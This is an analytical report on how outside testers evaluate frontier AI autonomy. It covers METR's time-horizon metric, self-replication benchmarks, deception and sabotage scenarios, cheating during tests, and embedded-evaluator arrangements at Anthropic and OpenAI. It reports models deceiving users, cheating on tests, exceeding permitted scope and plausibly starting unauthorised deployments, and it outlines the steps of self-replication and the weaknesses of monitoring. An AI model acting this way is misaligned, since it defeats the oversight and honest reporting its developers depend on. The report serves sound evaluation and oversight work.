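Autonomy testing, which some developers call "autonomous systems" testing, examines what a model can do, or tends to do, when it acts over many steps without a person directing it. Testers use the label for at least four different questions, which have even less in common than the four kinds of weapon grouped under "CBRN".

| Question | Typical test | What a reassuring result leaves open |
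|---|---|---|
| Long tasks: can the model finish work that would take a skilled person hours or days? | Software projects that a program can score | Whether the model would do better with more time or better tools |
| AI research: can it do the work that produces better AI models? | Research engineering tasks with a limited budget | Whether it could speed up research in ways the tasks don't measure |
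| Replication: can it get money and computers, copy itself and keep the copies running? | Separate simulations of each step | Whether a person could help it past the step where it failed |
| Deception and hidden goals: does it mislead people or sabotage work unasked? | Invented scenarios in which misbehaviour gives it an advantage | Whether it behaves the same way in real use |

Performance on long tasks, AI research and replication depends on capability, while deception depends largely on propensity, but they are connected. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR considered three ways the model might cause a catastrophe: automating AI research, replicating without permission, and strategic sabotage. A model would probably have to work alone for a long time to do any of these, so failure on long tasks is reassuring about all three. Testers learn much less from success, because the model might still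 be bad at hiding what it does, or have no tendency to try.

A model's results can be reassuring on one autonomy question and worrying on another. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored far below the alert level for AI research and solved only one of four challenges that required stealth. But outside testers found that it had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in some circumstances. Reporting only that the model "passed" or "failed" its autonomy tests would therefore be misleading.

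According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the AI agents that developers were using inside their own companies in early 2026 could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. A tester who gave the agents only software projects would have overestimated how well they could act against someone trying to stop them.

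### The label in Google's reports

Google's 2023 report, *Gemini*, listed autonomous replication among the areas in which the company had chosen outside experts. Its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 Pro listed societal, cyber and CBRN risks but not autonomy. That list began with "such as", so the omission doesn't prove that no outsider tested the model's autonomy. Listing an area of expertise also doesn't show what the experts did.

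In 2025, the list for Gemini 2.5 Pro included autonomy again, as "autonomous systems". By then, the outside testers were focusing on deception, scheming and sabotage instead of long tasks. Google concluded that the model had not reached Google's threshold for deceptive alignment.

Outsiders ran two sets of tests on Gemini 3 Pro. Google describes the first, on "autonomous systems risks", as a test of whether the model tends to pursue goals covertly or act deceptively. Some scenarios tested whether it would deceive a user or developer about what it had done. Others imitated AI research inside a company and tested whether it would sabotage the work when nobody was monitoring it.

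These tests produced the finding about strategic deception. Google's experts accepted that similar behaviour could occasionally occur in real use and might affect users' experience. Google doesn't say how often the model deceived anyone or in how many scenarios, so readers can't judge what "substantial" means.

The second set of tests measured whether the model could sabotage AI research if it tried. The outside testers found it better at this than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They judged that it probably could not cause a catastrophe this way while Google used it internally. Google's experts agreed, because the model could not yet reliably carry out such work from start to finish without help.

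Google's judgement that this deception was very unlikely to cause severe harm depends on the model being weak at stealth. That argument is reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro, but it fails once a model is good enough at stealth. Gemini 4 Argon could already be good enough, since it may be close to Google's stealth threshold. If it is as prone to this deception as Gemini 3 Pro, Google will need another reason to expect no severe harm, such as evidence that its monitoring would catch the behaviour.

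Google doesn't describe any outside test of Gemini 3 Pro for replication or for general ability to complete long tasks. Readers who remember the 2023 list might assume that outsiders had been testing replication all along.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI models' ability to complete long tasks is METR's 50% time horizon. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who helped introduce it at METR, define it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

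To calculate it, METR first has people with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P*(*t*) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For example, if *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks.

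eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that a model's time horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, not how long the model runs. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives two of METR's reference points: training a classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

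In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that frontier models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

### Why the time horizon stopped working for the strongest models

To measure a model's limit, METR needs enough tasks the model cannot complete. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. It had introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, but only 5 of those 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

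The estimates became much less precise as models approached this ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, but Lee says nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

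A simplified example shows how much can depend on a few tasks. Suppose the five longest tasks all take 16 hours, *β* is 1, and METR estimates the horizon from those tasks alone. If a model solves two of the five, its horizon is about 11 hours. If it solves three, its horizon more than doubles, to 24 hours. METR's real estimates are steadier because they also use the shorter tasks, but those tasks reveal little about the limit of a model that solves nearly all of them.

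METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that its time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR no longer gives precise estimates above 16 hours. According to The Decoder, METR thinks the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. That makes them useful for detecting a very large jump in capability, but not for measuring how close a model is to a threshold.

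#### When the model cheats

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR counted cheating. METR (2026) evaluated the model before its release in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. R&D World gives the results of three ways of scoring the same attempts:

| How METR treated attempts with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
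|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high partly because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several long tasks, and there were few long tasks to begin with. METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

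Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success may credit the model with a skill it doesn't have. Experts can sometimes tell whether the model could have done the task without cheating by reading the record of what it did. Google did this when Gemini 3 Pro took unintended shortcuts in two of Google's cyber challenges, and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. Reviewing these records takes much longer when a model cheats often and the tasks are long.

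The cheating is also evidence about propensity. A model that breaks the rules of a test to get a better score may break other rules when it is struggling with a task. The high rate of cheating may be more useful than any of the three time horizons to someone deciding whether to let Sol work unsupervised.

#### METR's new tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. The researchers tested models that were already public, so their findings came too late to inform the decisions to release those models.

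Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says METR added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

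These additions address the shortage of hard tasks but introduce other problems. METR relies on estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks, and an error in those estimates directly changes the time horizon. The judgement tasks need human graders, whose standards may differ. METR's staff know a lot about AI evaluations, but a different group might have seen some use in a design they rejected.

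### Whether benchmark tasks resemble real work

Even a precise time horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks are too unrealistic to show much about what AI will do in the world. He draws partly on METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program must be able to score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, so its estimates of how long people take may be wrong too.

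Ramez Naam makes a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that developers have published about their own work. OpenAI's figures are the most detailed. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

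If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's curve to them, we get a rough 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, far below METR's estimates for the strongest models of early 2026. The comparison is loose because the models differ and OpenAI's researchers may step in when an agent could have finished alone. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that METR's horizon considerably overstates how long models can work unaided on ordinary research.

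An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models. An average across all tasks would hide the areas where an agent needs almost no help.

Naam's argument is stronger as a criticism of forecasts than as a reason to worry less about safety. Some dangerous work is much more like a benchmark than like ordinary research. A program that exploits a software flaw either works or doesn't, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. METR lists finding vulnerabilities among the tasks where progress is easy to check and agents do well. A model could therefore be mediocre at research and still be dangerous as an autonomous hacker.

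### Tests of AI research

Google uses RE-Bench to test how well its models can do AI research. The benchmark has seven machine learning tasks that each take a person several hours. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google left out two tasks that required internet access and allowed 16 attempts of up to two hours at each of the other five. The model scored about twice as high as Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest.

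A model reaches one of Google's thresholds for AI research when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google argues that RE-Bench covers only a small part of what researchers do, so a model that scores badly on it is unlikely to speed up research much. This reasoning is good while scores stay low, but once they are high, Google will need a test of what RE-Bench leaves out, such as choosing a research direction and keeping a project going for weeks.

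METR has tried measuring AI research in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a human produce the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and the human above it. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

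METR gave six models a late, already highly optimised version of the training code and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

Unlike a pass mark, this measure lets testers see small improvements well before a model can replace a researcher. But the human baseline is uncertain. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% of extra speed, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved. The result also comes from one contest in which the easy improvements had already been made, and the same models might have been better value on a new problem.

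### Tests of self-replication

A model that could copy itself onto computers nobody was watching might be impossible to switch off. The UK's AISI built one of the most detailed public tests of this ability, *RepliBench* (2025). Its 86 tasks cover four stages: obtaining resources, getting a copy of the model's weights, installing the copy on other computers, and keeping it running. Testers run the tasks separately in controlled settings, so no model has to replicate.

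AISI grouped the tasks into 20 families. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of them when given ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions, it reached that level in 9 families. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could already do many of the steps involved and were improving quickly.

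A model's success on separate parts of a task can make the whole task look easier than it is. If a model has a 50% chance at each of four stages and gets one attempt, its chance of completing all four is about 6%. If it gets ten independent attempts at each stage, the chance is more than 99%. In practice, a model could try more than once, but its attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a failure might alert someone or use up the money. We can't tell which calculation is closer to the truth by testing each stage separately.

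Replication could also be easier than it appears from the tests. A person who wanted the model to spread could get it past the identity checks. For an open-weight model, the second stage, stealing the weights, is unnecessary because anyone can download them.

The models that AISI tested are now old. METR's more recent Frontier Risk Report assessed agents inside AI companies and found that they could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment but not hide a large one or protect it from a determined effort to shut it down. Keeping copies running therefore still seemed to be the main obstacle in early 2026. METR expected this to change within months, so an outside test of one generation of models is a poor basis for releasing the next.

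### What public benchmarks leave out

When no outsider has tested a model for these abilities, its scores on public benchmarks are little help. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues used a language model to sort nearly 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks according to a list of capabilities and propensities drawn up for the EU's AI rules. They found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, which are the abilities most relevant to losing control of a model.

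Most of the relevant questions concerned models' tendency to make things up and the reliability of their performance, which is understandable because such questions are easy to write and mark. A developer can therefore publish excellent results on dozens of well-known benchmarks without giving any direct evidence about loss of control. The study doesn't show that nobody tests for it, because it examined popular general benchmarks, not specialist tests like *RepliBench*.

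### Testing what models tend to do

Testers disagree about how to study deception and sabotage. Google's outside testers used invented scenarios in which the model could gain an advantage by misbehaving. When METR assessed agents inside AI companies, it put little weight on such demonstrations or on benchmarks of how prone models are to misbehave. It relied more on real incidents, including some that companies reported to it privately, and on cases where agents cheated in its own tests.

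METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively, or went beyond what users had allowed, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. When a model lies about finishing its work, its developer can probably find many cases and train against them. A model that patiently worked to gain power would be much more dangerous and might leave few incidents to study.

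Incidents are real events, but they are known only if someone notices and reports them, and the reports rarely count the occasions when the model behaved well. Invented scenarios provide that count and can be repeated on each new model. However, the model may detect that it is being tested, and a scenario designed to elicit misbehaviour may have little in common with normal work.

A developer can build a test from an incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built the evaluation of authorised targets, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did badly and GPT-6 Astra did well. It gives the model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its permitted scope. OpenAI tested Sol without the safeguards it uses in production, so the result is better evidence of the model's tendencies than of what a customer would have seen. A test like this is good at showing whether a known problem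 has come back, but is less likely to reveal a new one.

### Why outsiders do so little autonomy testing

Autonomy testing is thin partly because it is expensive. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average, while METR allowed up to $10,000 for a single run of the speedrun. At that price, the 50 attempts needed to exclude success rates above about 6% would cost $500,000 for one model and one task. It would also cost $18,000 to pay three experts to complete a 40-hour task, at the $150 hourly rate METR assumed for the speedrun, and a useful set would need dozens of such tasks.

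Scoring adds to the expense, since testers may have to read long records to see whether the model cheated or made real progress. With the speedrun, METR had to separate improvements of about 1% from noise. Experts have to judge the quality of work on open-ended tasks, and they may disagree. Whether the result is worrying or reassuring, developers or critics can then reasonably question it.

Very few groups can also do this work. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after release or skip it entirely. Maintaining old measurements also takes effort. When METR introduced its larger set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available and others needed major changes to their software (METR, 2026).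 If METR is busy or a developer doesn't invite it, there may be nobody with comparable experience to replace it.

Finally, experts don't agree on which dangers autonomy tests should look for. With biological weapons, testers can study past attacks and known laboratory methods. Google calls its scenarios for harm from automated AI research "abstract, uncertain, and novel", and doesn't estimate the harm numerically because there is no historical data. It also hasn't tied its misalignment results to explicit rules about what risk it will accept.

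It is hard for an outside finding to affect a release when the developer hasn't said what result would change its plans. Google, for example, had no stated rate of deception that would have delayed Gemini 3 Pro. Before testing begins, a developer could write down which kinds of deception matter, in which settings, and how often the model would have to show them for the company to hold back the release or restrict what the model could do unsupervised. It could do this without waiting for experts to agree about distant scenarios.

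## Access, time, independence and the rules on external testing

Even well-designed tasks can lead to the wrong conclusion if testers see too little of the model, have too little time with it or can't publish their findings. The third premise of the argument for release is that the developer gave testers what they needed. Readers often can't check this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

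### Grades of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can give outside testers: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, though the outputs sometimes include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers examine everything the model computes and train it further.

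Developers can give external testers information such as what the model was trained on, how it scored on internal tests and how its safeguards work. The time testers get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They combine model access and information into three access levels. The questions in the last column below follow from the techniques each level allows.

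| Level | What testers get | When it might be suitable | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk | Can the model do this task when asked? Can a user get past its refusals? |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | Models with significant jumps in capability | Is a low score due to inability or to a poor test? How likely is a rare harmful answer? Do the developer's own results hold up? |
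| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results | What could an attacker get by retraining the model? Does the model recognise the test, and does that change its behaviour? |

A little extra access, such as seeing the probability a model gives each word, can help testers measure rare harmful answers. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who sample 50 answers have a 95% chance of missing it (0.999^50 is about 0.951). If they can see the probabilities, they can multiply together those for each word in the answer to get the 1-in-1,000 figure without waiting for the model to produce it. This covers only one wording, so the chance of a harmful answer in any wording could be higher.

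More access can also help testers correct results that are too alarming, because with more time and context they can rerun a test that gave a surprising result and look for a mistake in the set-up.

A developer may restrict some kinds of access more than others. Google's outside testers had several weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only black-box access. They had time to design new tests, but they couldn't retrain the model to see what a skilled attacker might get it to do. Retraining matters most for open-weight models, because once a developer releases the weights, every attacker has white-box access. Outside testers with only black-box access to such a model are therefore testing a weaker threat than the public will face.

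### The case for looking inside the model

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing a finished model from outside isn't enough. For example, an outsider with black-box access can't repeat Anthropic's experiment on the internal patterns of Claude Opus 4.6 and has to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

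Apollo also wants to examine how a model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
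3. The model never attempted it while the developer was using the model internally.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind it.

Outsiders can test the second claim on a finished model, though evaluation awareness makes this harder. They need training data and checkpoints to test the first, and records of the model's use inside the company to test the third. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to want over what users had asked for as reinforcement learning progressed. Testers who have only the last checkpoint can't see a trend like this. Apollo has an interest in making this argument, since it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument about what a single checkpoint can reveal doesn't depend on that interest.

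#### Security objections

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues describe several risks. An evaluator could leak methods for getting past the safeguards, or misuse a version of the model that has none. Word probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Developers also have to spend staff time setting up and supervising access.

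The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the outcome might have been worse if the key had given access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

Most of these objections concern how developers give access, and other industries have found ways to manage similar risks. Auditors often work on site, with temporary accounts that show them only what they need. Developers can also let testers run certain white-box experiments through an interface without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with the main risks, but acknowledge that some more advanced tools, which would let outsiders run computations on a model without seeing its confidential details, are still too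 inefficient or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

### Models that developers use before releasing them

Testing a model shortly before release, even with white-box access, is too late to prevent any harm from its earlier use inside the company. Developers use new models internally, often for months, to write code, run experiments and help train other models.

Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo is also concerned that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, testing the model would not reveal whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model is running, or whether staff respond quickly to alerts.

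Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors assess the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because harm can occur even if the company never releases the model.

Outsiders who see only public models can also misjudge how fast the danger is growing. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. He says someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one sudden jump and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models made that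 argument untenable.

The study also shows how hard it is to publish such findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot". He argued that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. This is a serious reason, but METR says the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, so readers can see only part of the evidence for those conclusions.

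### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside look at internal use so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR:

- access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their unedited reasoning
- non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing

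METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start unauthorised deployments, and on that basis concluded that they could plausibly have started small deployments but not robust ones.

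METR also drew on an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing a released model would not have produced this direct evidence about a safeguard.

METR is unusually frank about the limits of the exercise:

- Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information.
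- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR depends on good working relationships with the companies. This influenced the design of the pilot and made METR slower to contest redactions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

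Letting companies leave silently could bias the exercise. If the company with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a reassuring report about the others without knowing that one had left. There is no sign that this happened, and some companies might not have joined without the option. The redactions seem less serious here than in the November study. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

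Testers' need for good relations with developers is harder to remove, and money alone won't remove it. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months but are employed by another organisation. The idea became prominent in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

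Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no significant other business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with expertise in different priority risks.
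3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers may require redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees.

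OpenAI soon published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, is that assessors should give OpenAI time to fix the problems they find before publishing them. This is normal practice for security flaws, because publishing them early helps attackers. It is less clearly appropriate when assessors find that a company's safety claims are wrong, since the public may need to know before the company corrects them.

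#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

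Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. In return, the team must not share what it learns with anyone else at METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, for model evaluations and adversarial testing.

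These terms come fairly close to what the open letter asked for, at least for METR. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Future evaluators may not get the same terms unless a rule requires companies to offer them.

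#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will assess | Access | Publication |
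|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a later test of its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | — |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
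| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Critics soon objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

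The best evidence that the critics are right comes from one of the assessors. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI has also acknowledged that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

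Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned an incident that nobody had written down and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Apollo calls its rights to describe such limits "meta-transparency". Transluce has similar rights and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

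Under Transluce's agreement, the public also won't see any results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally until OpenAI releases it, even though a main reason for embedding evaluators was to learn about unreleased models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, which could still influence the company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI's own researchers. That is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, so it shouldn't count for much as an independent check.

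Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. His assessment seems fair. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, so its full results can't have informed any model that OpenAI released in 2026.

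#### Whether there is enough time

Embedding doesn't guarantee enough time either. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they were initially given two days on site, and that later invitations extended this to six.

METR reported in August that the agents involved had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators had six days on site, so each would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day to cover them all. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation was still valuable, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account.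 But it shows that deep access is of limited use without enough people and time to examine the material.

### Which domains embedded evaluators cover

Nearly all the embedded work that developers have announced concerns loss of control, specifically whether models deceive or subvert their developers and whether monitoring would catch them. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report cover automated AI research and misalignment. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

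This is useful, because outside testing of autonomy has been thin and outsiders can't do it well without access to the company. It does much less for the other domains:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** SecureBio is reviewing what Anthropic has written, not testing the model itself.
- **Cyber attacks.** None of OpenAI's four assessors has cyber capability as its subject. Faculty's evaluations at Anthropic might include it.
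- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** No developer has announced an embedded evaluator for either.
- **Persuasion.** Transluce will review how OpenAI tests for manipulative behaviour, not how well a model can change people's minds.

Ordinary testing before release can cover a wider range of dangers than embedded evaluators do. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception, the feasibility of plans for laboratory work, and offensive cyber capability. A developer that replaced such tests with embedded evaluators would get much better evidence about one danger but lose evidence about several others.

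Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may focus on one area, but they want the audits together to cover every important risk. Nobody is currently responsible for making sure they do. Developers choose evaluators one at a time, and the evaluators with the most experience working inside companies mostly study loss of control.

### What the rules require

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside tests in particular domains. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess the most capable models for four kinds of risk: CBRN, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for these risks, with two exceptions:

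- The model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.
- The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through an open call, and has not found any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception resembles Google's practice of sending outsiders only its most capable models, and it could cover many smaller releases. The second could matter most for nuclear and chemical risks, where few private groups have the expertise. The Code also treats CBRN as one kind of risk, so it seems a developer could commission a biology test and no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests.

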